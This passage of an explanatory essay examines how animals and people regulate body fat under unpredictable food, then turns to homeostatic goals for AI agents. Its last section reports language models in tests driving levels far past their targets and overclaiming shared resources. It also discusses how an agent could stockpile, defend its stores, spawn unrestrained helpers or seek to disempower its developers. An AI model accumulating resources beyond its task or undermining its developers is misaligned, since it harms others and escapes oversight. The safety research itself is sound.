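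The twins gained about 8 kilograms on average. Even if all of that had been fat tissue, it would have contained only about 62,000 kilocalories, so their bodies burned at least a quarter of the surplus. Part of this energy went to digesting more food and moving a heavier body.

Four months later, the twins had lost 7 of the 8 kilograms. Returning to their usual meals would have lowered their weight even without any regulation, but probably not so fast. If each extra kilogram raises energy use by 25 kilocalories a day, 8 kilograms would burn at most 24,000 kilocalories in four months, which is the energy in less than 4 kilograms of fat tissue. The twins had therefore probably been eating less than usual, although some may have been trying to lose weight.

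The body seems to respond less to small excesses. Lund and colleagues cite one study in which three days of overfeeding did not reduce later eating, and another in which 21 days reduced it markedly. Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterwards. People who are already overweight account for most of this gain. By contrast, some healthy people with a BMI of 17.5 or less want to gain weight and find it very difficult.

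Nobody has identified the signal that makes the body resist excess fat. Leptin doesn't fully explain this resistance, because leptin levels return to normal within a couple of days after overfeeding, while the animals are still eating little. In 1959, Hervey surgically joined pairs of rats so that they shared a blood supply, then damaged the hypothalamus of one rat in each pair. That rat overate and became obese, but its partner lost interest in food and became very thin. Something in the fat rat's blood had apparently suppressed its partner's appetite, and researchers still disagree about whether it was leptin.

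### A raised target, a weak limit or none

People who get fat when food is plentiful might have a high target for body fat, a high or faulty upper limit, or no limit. These possibilities predict different responses to extra weight.

| | After a large forced gain | Small gains over the years | Where the gain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised target | Weight returns to the target | The body reverses them, unless the target is rising | At the target |
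| Weak upper limit | Weight falls until it is below the limit | The body tolerates them | At a limit that differs between people |
| No limit | The body does nothing to reverse the gain | They accumulate | When food or storage capacity runs out |

The last possibility fits the evidence worst. The twins lost most of the weight they had gained, and people who are naturally thin resist gaining any. Mice that cannot make leptin become enormously fat but eventually stop gaining. Further genetic changes can make them fatter still, so they had not stopped because their bodies could hold no more fat. A heavier body also burns more energy, so even without regulation a person's weight levels off unless they keep increasing how much they eat.

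The other two are harder to choose between. The twins' almost complete recovery suggests a target, or an upper limit close to their starting weight. Holiday weight that never comes off suggests a zone with little regulation, but the target could also be rising slowly, as it apparently did in the rats that kept getting fatter after hypothalamic damage.

Overfeeding the same people twice, ten years apart, could show whether those who gained weight in between had drifted up towards a fixed upper limit or whether their target had risen with their weight. If the limit is fixed, their bodies should start to resist further gain sooner the second time, after a smaller increase. If the target has risen, their bodies should resist after about the same increase as before.

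## The insurance hypothesis: unpredictable food and body fat in birds and people, 1995 to 2026

In 1995 the American doctor William Dietz described an obese girl whose parents lived on welfare. The family often ran out of money for food before the next cheque, and relied on cheap, energy-dense food to avoid going hungry. As Bateson and Pepper (2023) recount in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, Dietz thought this diet was the most likely reason for the girl's weight. But he also suggested that her body might have adapted to repeated shortages by storing more fat. In that case, her circumstances would have raised the amount of fat her body defended, even without unusual genes.

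Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, developed Dietz's second suggestion into what they call the insurance hypothesis. Food insecurity means limited or unpredictable access to adequate food, and need not mean eating less in total. Building on the bird models of Lima and his successors, in which animals benefit from carrying more fat when food is less reliable, they propose that people and other vertebrates have inherited mechanisms that respond to signs of unreliable food by storing fat, and that these mechanisms are a major cause of obesity today. Hundreds of papers on food insecurity and body weight had followed Dietz's, but Nettle and colleagues found none that cited the bird models.

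### A target that depends on the food supply

Nettle and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model. In each period, an animal finds food with probability p and decides how much to eat, up to 10 units. It burns 1 unit per period. It is certain to starve with no reserves, has an even chance of starving with 1 unit, and is safe with 2. Each extra unit it carries raises its risk of dying from other causes, such as predators, by 1%. They find the best eating rule for each value of p by computing backwards through 100 periods.

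| Chance of finding food (p) | Reserves at which the animal should start eating | Chance of finding nothing for five periods in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 units | 0% |
| 80% | 4 units | 0.03% |
| 40% | 7 units | 7.8% |

The last column shows why the best reserve grows as food becomes less secure. At every level of insecurity, though, the animal stops eating when its reserves are high enough.

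In the model, the animal knows p. A real animal has to estimate p from experience, so the hypothesis depends on what the animal treats as a sign of insecurity.

### Starlings with unreliable food

In an early test published in 1990, Ekman and Hake gave captive greenfinches the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the 11 birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule. Most later work has used European starlings.

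For *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance* (2021), Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues kept 69 young wild-caught starlings in aviaries for 19 weeks. About half always had food. The others had none for five hours a day, five days a week, starting at random times. In week 19, the food-insecure birds were 2.1 grams (about 2.7%) heavier than the birds that always had food. They also had more fat, with an average score of 3.6 compared with 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 8.

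The difference in weight was almost zero in weeks 5 and 8 and was not statistically significant over the whole experiment, but the difference in fat scores was significant. The person who scored all the birds knew which group each was in, but a second scorer, who did not know, largely agreed with her on a sample of 14.

Bateson, Andrews and colleagues (2021), in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, used feeding stations that weighed starlings when they came to eat. They ran four small experiments with 12 birds in total. In three, food was unavailable for 12 randomly chosen 20-minute periods each day. In the fourth, the birds had to peck a key to get ten seconds of access to food, and the chance that a peck worked fell from 100% to 40% and then 20%.

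Within a week or two, the birds weighed 1.5 grams more at dusk, although they were eating 13% less. For a 75-gram starling, that gain is closer to 2% than to the figure of about 3% that Bateson and colleagues give. Weight at dawn is a better guide to fat because the gut is empty, and it rose by only half a gram, which was not significant. Some of the gain at dusk may therefore have been undigested food. Even so, the birds did not lose weight, although eating less should have made them lighter.

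Lighter birds gained more than heavier ones, as one would expect if they were all moving towards a similar target. Birds that had to compete harder for a place at the feeder also gained more. In two of the experiments, weight at dusk fell back to its original level when reliable food returned.

### Where the energy came from

To make up for the shortage, the starlings in the pecking experiment pecked more often and ate faster when food appeared, but they still got less food overall. In two experiments, the researchers burned samples of the birds' droppings to measure the energy left in them. Droppings from food-insecure birds contained only about 1% less energy per gram, far too little to offset the missing food.

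The birds must therefore have used less energy, although nobody measured this directly. Resting more does not clearly explain the saving, because insecure birds rested more in one experiment and less in part of another.

Andrews and colleagues found signs that food-insecure birds put less into maintaining their bodies. They pulled out a tail feather from each bird and measured how fast it grew back. The new feathers averaged 53.9 millimetres in the food-insecure birds and 56.2 in the others. They also measured telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes and shorten with age. The longest telomeres were shorter in the food-insecure birds, but average telomere length did not differ significantly.

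Similarly, black-capped chickadees with unpredictable food gained fat but had lower fevers when researchers challenged their immune systems. If birds gain extra fat by cutting back on repairs and immune defences, then fat has a disadvantage that the original models left out. It is less certain that this shortens their lives. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that zebra finches with unreliable food lived longer in one experiment.

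### Birds that do not fatten

An animal can build a reserve only if it gets enough food. Bateson and Pepper compare two experiments on starlings. The birds gained weight in one that cut feeding time unpredictably by 29% and lost weight in another that cut it by 40%.

Zebra finches do not gain weight when their food becomes unpredictable. The great tits that Broggi and Nilsson tested did not either, although they used less energy. Too few experiments have used comparable methods to show whether these are real differences between species.

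It is also hard to tell whether birds respond to unpredictability itself or just to gaps between meals. In one experiment, starlings gained more weight when food disappeared at random than when it disappeared for the second half of every hour. But the random schedule sometimes left birds without food for several half-hours in a row, so the gaps were longer too. In another experiment, a four-hour gap caused the same gain whether it came at a random time or at the same time each day.

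Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, separated the two more clearly. They took food away from 16 starlings for five hours on 16 of 32 days. For half the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour before each removal. The other birds saw green just as often, but it did not predict when food would disappear.

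The birds with a useful warning learned what it meant. They ate less before a gap, although the researchers had expected them to eat more. They still lost less weight during the gap, which suggests they had started saving energy in advance. Their weight was also steadier and lower overall than that of the birds without a useful warning.

This is the best evidence so far that unpredictability matters in itself, but it is not conclusive. Both groups gained weight over the 32 days, by an average of 1.9%, and the birds without a useful warning did not gain it measurably faster. With only eight birds in each group and a weighing every three or four days, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Both groups also ate more as the weeks passed, unlike the birds in the earlier starling experiments, so saving energy is not the only way starlings gain weight.

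### Rats after an unpredictable diet

Bateson and Pepper describe an experiment in which female rats spent 12 weeks on meals that varied unpredictably in number and size, while control rats got regular meals with the same total energy. Both groups got slightly less food than they would have chosen, and the rats on unpredictable meals did not gain extra weight during this period. When all the rats could eat freely, those that had been on unpredictable meals gained more. They also lost weight more slowly during a 24-hour fast, which suggests that they were using less energy.

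The extra gain came after the food insecurity had ended. If the rats had adjusted their fat to the current food supply, reliable food should have made them leaner. They may have needed more than a few days of reliable food to lower their estimate of the risk of shortage.

The effect may last much longer if food insecurity comes early in life. In *Adolescent Food Insecurity in Female Rodents and Susceptibility to Diet-induced Obesity*, Spaulding, Hoffman and colleagues gave adolescent female rats unpredictable access to food. As adults on a fattening diet, these rats gained more fat than other rats did, though they ate no more.

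### Food insecurity and weight in people

Researchers usually measure food insecurity with a questionnaire that asks people whether their food has run out before they could afford more, or whether they have worried that it would. Nettle and colleagues combined the results of 125 papers and found that food-insecure people had 21% higher odds of being overweight or obese.

Nearly all of this association came from women in rich countries, whose odds were about 50% higher if they were food-insecure. If 30 in 100 food-secure women are obese, odds 50% higher correspond to about 39 in 100 food-insecure women. Men in rich countries showed no significant association. The association was weak in children and, on average, close to zero in low- and middle-income countries.

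The true increase in odds may be smaller than 21%, because studies that find an association are more likely to be published. A standard correction for this bias lowers the figure to about 13%. More than half of the 301 associations in the analysis came from the United States.

More recent studies complicate the pattern. A later meta-analysis by Moosavian and colleagues reports a 1.42-fold risk of obesity among food-insecure people. *Long-term effect of food insecurity on body weight gain and metabolic risk* (2025) followed people in a poor, semi-arid part of Brazil from 2011 to 2022. Long-term food insecurity was associated with weight gain in adults under 60, although Brazil is a middle-income country.

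Mete, Sadıkoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, studied 859 adults at health centres in Turkey. Severe food insecurity roughly doubled the odds of obesity, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 12 of the 106 severely food-insecure people were obese.

### Why women, and why mainly in rich countries?

Nettle and colleagues suggest that extra weight was a greater burden for men in the past, because men travelled further to hunt and fought more. In their model, when fat is a greater burden to carry, the best fat reserve is smaller and responds less to food insecurity. Men should then be very lean, but their weight has risen worldwide as steeply as women's. Nettle and colleagues accept that something other than food insecurity must be making men heavier, and that it could affect women too.

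In a commentary on the hypothesis, Higginson, McNamara and Dall propose instead that women in male-dominated societies are in a similar position to low-ranking birds. Low-ranking willow tits carry more fat than dominant ones, and they lost weight when researchers removed the dominant birds from their flocks. The comparison is speculative but testable. If it is right, the difference between women and men should be smaller in more equal societies.

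Nettle and colleagues suggest that the type of food people eat explains the results in poorer countries. People who eat mostly bulky, low-energy food cannot rebuild a reserve quickly after a shortage, however large a reserve they need. In the team's simulations, food insecurity explained 77% of the variation in reserves when animals could eat large amounts of energy at once, but only 20% when they could not. This explanation fits a survey in Trinidad and Tobago, where food-insecure people were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. The results from Brazil and Turkey could also fit if energy-dense food has become cheap there.

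### What experiments on people show

Nobody has imposed food insecurity on people in an experiment and measured whether they get fatter. The available experiments test parts of the hypothesis.

In four trials, women followed a regular or an irregular meal pattern for two weeks each. The regular pattern was six meals a day at fixed times. The irregular one varied between three and nine meals, averaging six, with the same total energy. On the irregular pattern, the women burned less energy digesting and processing their food. They did not gain significant weight in two weeks, but might have over a longer period. They knew the schedule in advance, so the trials tested irregular eating rather than uncertainty.

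Three other experiments tested the effect of uncertainty without changing what people ate. Participants watched a video about food shortages caused by climate change or a video unrelated to food. Women who watched the video about shortages then showed a stronger preference for energy-dense foods. A preference stated just after a video does not show that people would gain weight, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

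Food-insecure people eat more than others when researchers give them unlimited food. In one American study, volunteers lived for three days in a research unit with free vending machines, and the food-insecure ones ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than the rest. They cannot eat that much extra all the time, because over a year it would add up to the energy in about 33 kilograms of fat tissue, although a heavier body would burn some of it.

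In everyday life, food-insecure women report eating about the same amount as other women, or less. This resembles the starlings, which ate quickly when they could but did not eat more in total. The women's reports could also be inaccurate, because people tend to under-report what they eat, and heavier people do so more. A study that kept people in a sealed chamber for 24 hours found no difference in energy use between food-secure and food-insecure participants. But most participants were men, and they had little room to move, so the study could have missed lower energy use in food-insecure women or from reduced physical activity.

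### Poverty and cheap food

Poverty can cause both food insecurity and obesity, so the two could go together even if neither affects the other. Nettle and colleagues reply that the association was only slightly weaker in analyses that adjusted for income and other social factors. That makes poverty less likely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out, because two women with the same income may still differ in debts, working hours and the shops they can reach.

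Studies that follow people as their circumstances change would be more convincing. Nettle and colleagues knew of only one study that compared changes in food insecurity with changes in weight, and it found no association. Bateson and Pepper consider this result weak evidence against the hypothesis, because measuring food insecurity twice doubles the error.

Dietz preferred the simpler explanation that poor families eat fattening food because it is cheap. *From pantry to physiology* (Blank, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises cheap energy-dense food, along with stress and cycles of going without food and then overeating. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* (2026) found that moderate food insecurity was associated with 48% higher odds of obesity, but severe insecurity had no significant association with it. The researchers concluded that diet quality was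 the main link. Severely insecure teenagers may also have had too little food to gain weight, like the starlings that lost 40% of their feeding time.

Protein could be part of the explanation, because some researchers think that people keep eating until they have had enough of it. Suppose someone needs 75 grams of protein a day (300 kilocalories). They would have to eat 2,000 kilocalories if protein supplies 15% of the energy in their diet, and about 2,300 if it supplies only 13%. Mete and colleagues found that food-insecure people in Turkey ate less protein-rich food and more cereals. However, food-insecure women do not report eating more in total, which is a problem for this and any other explanation based on overeating.

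Abundant food can also increase eating, even when the supply is secure. *Intermittency and Predictability of a Cafeteria Diet Shape Food Intake* (2026) varied when rats could eat a range of tasty, fattening foods. The rats ate most when these foods were always available.

Bateson and Pepper reply that the diet and insurance explanations are compatible. Insurance explains why a tendency to store more fat might have evolved, and a craving for energy-dense food could be one way the body does this. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the insurance hypothesis harder to test, because evidence that diet has an effect no longer counts against it. In experiments, starlings and rats gained weight without any change in what they ate, so a worse diet is not necessary for weight gain, at least in those species.

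A trial could separate the two explanations in people by guaranteeing some food-insecure women a weekly delivery of the same foods they already buy, in the same amounts. If insecurity itself raises the defended level of fat, these women should slowly lose weight compared with women who get no guarantee. If the cheap diet is responsible, their weight should hardly change.

### From birds to people

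Gaining weight immediately makes it harder for a starling to fly, while a person can gain several kilograms without comparable danger. A referee quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* raised this difference as a limitation of the starling research. Halsey's *Keeping slim when food is abundant* contrasts the precise control of weight in small songbirds with the rise of human obesity. Speakman treats unpredictable food as a negligible influence on fat storage compared with the risk of illness.

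In *Adaptive principles of weight regulation* (2017), their response to the commentaries, Nettle and colleagues agreed that the evidence was "equivocal and only partially supportive", but still defended the hypothesis as one part of an explanation. Bateson and Pepper say that the starlings show only that the food supply can change the level at which an animal regulates its weight, and that they are not a model of obesity.

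Higginson, McNamara and Dall ask why people in rich countries, who are very unlikely to starve, should store fat as if they might. People may misjudge the risk. The brain may even treat a large fat store as evidence that the environment makes one necessary, in which case being fat would raise the target level of body fat.

Suppose a person's target is 10 kilograms of fat plus a fraction b of the fat they already have. If b is 0.5, their fat settles at 20 kilograms, where it equals the target. If b is 0.8, it settles at 50 kilograms. If b is 1, the target is always 10 kilograms more than they have, so storing never slows. A system that regulates its store could therefore accumulate without limit. The starlings show no sign of this, since heavier birds gained less, and birds lost the extra weight they had carried at dusk when food became reliable again.

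### The size of the effect

The gains in the starling experiments were about 2 to 3% of body weight. Parker and colleagues also found that the birds lost weight on a day without food, gained more than they had lost on the next full day, and then lost part of the excess although food was still unlimited. The birds seemed to be returning to a level they defend, even if that level was slowly rising, because birds that stored as much as they could would have kept the excess.

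An average weight gain of 3% would be enough to produce an association like the one in people. Suppose that 30% of food-secure women are obese and that body mass index follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. If food insecurity made women 3% heavier, about 35% of food-insecure women would be obese, and their odds of obesity would be about 25% higher. The 50% increase in odds among women in rich countries would require an average gain of about 5.5%.

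For a woman 1.65 metres tall and of average weight for this group, 5.5% is 4 kilograms. At that height, the threshold for severe obesity is 41 kilograms above the top of the healthy range.

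## The same question about artificial agents, 2014 to 2026

Researchers have to infer the level of fat that a starling or a person defends, but the designer of an artificial agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) can specify the level it defends. This makes it easier to work out when regulating a need leads to accumulation.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. The designer usually chooses the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from homeostasis instead. They describe the body as a set of regulated quantities, such as glucose and temperature. If hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, the body's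 "drive" is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and n and m determine how steeply drive rises with that distance. The reward for a meal is the drive before the meal minus the drive after it.

If there is one quantity, n is 4 and m is 2, then drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose an agent is 6 units below its set point and each meal adds 5. The first meal reduces the drive from 36 to 1, for a reward of 35. The second leaves the agent 4 units above the set point and raises the drive to 16, for a reward of −15, so the agent does best to stop after one meal.

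The two rewards add up to 20, which is the starting drive minus the final drive. Any other route between the same two states gives the same total, even one that nearly starves the agent. Keramati and Gutkin therefore have the agent discount later rewards, or give them less weight. They prove that maximising discounted reward is the same as minimising discounted deviations from the set point. In one simulation, an agent began 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions would help. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units away.

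The model can also produce overeating. Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for very tasty food, and the simulated agents settled above their set point. With the squared drive and meals of one unit, a meal eaten d units above the set point has a penalty of 2d + 1, so the penalty cancels a bonus of 11 at 5 units. If drive rose linearly, every surplus meal would have a penalty of 1, and any larger bonus would keep the agent eating indefinitely. A penalty for excess therefore guarantees a limit only if it grows quickly enough.

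Stored food carries no penalty in this model because it changes none of the regulated quantities. It brings no direct reward either, but an agent could still learn to store it. Keramati and Gutkin explain that money gains value by predicting things that reduce drive, and that animals learn to act before a deficit appears. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which cools the body. Over eight days they cooled less and less, and when the signal came without ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. An agent could learn to gather food before winter in the same way, but its set point would not determine how much it gathered.

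*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied this approach to eating over longer periods, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applied it to pairs of agents in which one sometimes has to feed the other.

### The case for bounded goals

A standard worry in AI safety is an agent that maximises one quantity, such as the number of paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that homeostatic goals are safer because too much is as bad as too little, so excess harms the goal as well as whatever else the agent affects. An agent that has enough therefore has less reason to take extreme actions. If it has several such goals, extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

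Pihlakas treats instrumental goods, which are useful for getting other things, separately. They have no natural upper target, so he makes each extra unit worth less than the last. These diminishing returns encourage the agent to switch to a good it has less of.

This division roughly matches the difference between body fat and stores outside the body. Ground squirrels and migrating birds regulate their fat, while nobody has found a comparable signal for a tit's scattered seeds. But the hamsters changed how much they stored when their hoard changed size, so an external store can have a target too. Diminishing returns are a weaker restraint than a target, because another unit is always worth something. Chamberlain and Wilson's savers had diminishing returns, and the patient ones still accumulated without limit.

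### Agents in a small grid

Pihlakas, at first with co-author Joel Pyykkö, built a set of test environments to see whether agents can handle bounded goals. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares that contains things such as food, water, predators and coins. Depending on the environment, it loses points for having too little or too much food or water, or for being injured. Other environments test whether it uses up food that regrows, collects both gold and silver, or lets another agent eat.

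He trained agents with three common reinforcement-learning methods for about a million steps each. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model of the kind used in chatbots, and an agent that followed hand-written rules. These are the average scores when the layout of the grid varied:

| Environment | Random moves | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without an upper limit | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
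| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with target ranges | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 0.20 to 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One food source for two agents | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than random when they had to keep food within a target range. Simple rules succeeded, so the task was possible. When food regrew, random movement scored best, because an agent that took a while to find food gave it time to spread.

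The totals combine penalties for excess and shortage, so the low scores do not show that the agents ate too much. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. An agent that neglected both food and water would be more likely to produce this pattern than one that overate. GPT-4o mini also had only one test run in each environment.

### Language models with one target and with two

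*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four simpler tasks that used only numbers, with no grid. At each step, the model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with how much to consume. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

In one task, each of two models had to keep a single level near a target while random changes lowered it by an average of 1 unit per step. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. Both mostly succeeded.

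When regulating two independent levels, both models sometimes started well but then drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units at a time by step 99, and the level was 10,984 units above its target of 100. The model gained 325 points on that step but lost more than 100,000. In the published parts of the log, the other level stayed within about 10 units of its target.

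Another task offered two goods with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted from an even split to taking only the first good, and did so until the end. Its last step earned about 0.9 points for the harvest and lost 460 for imbalance. A hint about balancing improved performance, but some runs still failed.

However, the best strategy in this task is also to accumulate without limit. Harvesting has no drawback, so the model should take the full 10 units at every step and divide them sensibly between the two stores. The task can show whether an agent balances the stores, but not whether it would ever stop adding to them.

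Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to maximise by default and a tendency for models to copy their own recent answers. Copying fits the published logs particularly well. GPT-4o mini's runaway additions rose in steps of five (15, 20, 25, 30), and Claude's split shifted by one unit at a time, from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3. In a task with a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units when it could have taken 5 every time without depleting a full stock, so the same habit can lead a model to consume too little as well as too much. Continuing a number sequence can do as much damage as trying to maximise, but it may need a different remedy.

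It is also unclear how common the failures were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* explains that averages hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different goods. This is a good reason to publish individual runs, but a count of failed runs would have avoided the problem. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

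*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tested how much agents claim from a shared pool. Agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini claimed more than they needed even when instructed to maximise everyone's welfare. The average overclaim ratio was 0.64 without a limit on claims and 0.07 with a visible limit. Combining the visible limit with a rule to request only what was needed reduced the ratio to zero. Congestion pricing, which charges more when demand is high, reduced it to 0.04 without a limit.

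Agents can also treat a visible limit as a target. Those with low needs requested exactly the maximum in 16 of 256 decisions when they could see it, and in 2 of 256 when they could not. The researchers made the comparisons between rules after seeing the results, and they measured individual claims, not stores that grew over time. Still, the results suggest that rules and prices can curb excessive claims without any change to the underlying model.

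### More certainty from a larger store

None of these tests resolves a more basic objection to homeostatic goals. Imagine a heating system rewarded for keeping a house between 19 and 21 °C all winter. It has no reason to overheat the house, but it could run out of fuel. Suppose each spare tank halves that risk, to about 1 in 1,000 with ten tanks and about 1 in a million with twenty. A twenty-first tank would still make success slightly more likely. The penalty for excess applies only to the temperature, so nothing in the goal stops the system from buying more tanks.

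A limited goal can also be very large. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It would still start with Earth's resources, and could make the planet uninhabitable.

Satisfying one goal may also leave an agent freer to pursue others. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources. But it acknowledges that an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could then concentrate on that. Stamm's rats were similar in that they hoarded better after eating.

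The objection applies to an agent that plans ahead and values every improvement in its chance of success. An ordinary thermostat reacts only to the present temperature, so it never stockpiles fuel. In Fantino and Cabanac's line, hoarding likewise depends on a rat's present weight. But Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn to reduce future deviations, so a sufficiently capable one could learn that a larger store helps.

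A drawback to storing fuel can stop such an agent. If buying and keeping a tank is one ten-thousandth as bad as running out of fuel, the agent should buy 13 tanks, or 19 if it is a millionth as bad. As with a bird's fat, any drawback to storing makes the best reserve finite, but for an artificial agent the drawback has to affect the reward. If the tanks block a neighbour's driveway and the reward doesn't count this, the agent has no reason to stop.

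A limited horizon can have the same effect. If the reward covers only a 20-week winter and the house never burns more than one tank a week, 20 tanks are enough, as long as none leak or go missing. Ordinary discounting is less reliable, because it still gives distant years a very small weight.

Designers could also set a target for the store itself, for example by penalising the system for holding more than 15 tanks. But it might then save money for fuel instead, unless the target covered money too. It might also add locks, guards and spare sensors to make sure it always had exactly 15. The original objection about unlimited accumulation would then apply to the locks and sensors, so a target on the store still needs to be combined with a carrying cost or a limited horizon.

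An agent that is averse to effort could get around that restraint by creating a second agent without it. Pihlakas plans to test a related problem, in which an agent can create two kinds of helper and has to learn to create only the kind that is not a runaway maximiser.

### What animals can show about artificial agents

Animals show that a system can regulate a need in an uncertain world without accumulating indefinitely. Natural selection helped produce their limits, whether or not their brains represented the dangers of a large store. For an artificial agent, storing more has only the drawbacks that its designers build into its reward, training and surroundings. If it stores money or computer files, which are easy to keep, rich households may be a closer comparison than willow tits.

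Training could act like selection, but only if large stores harmed the agent during training. The homeostasis tests do not meet this condition, because whatever the agent consumes goes straight into the regulated level. A closer test would give the agent a separate store and apply the same checks that can reveal a target in an animal, which are removing half the store's contents or doubling its space.
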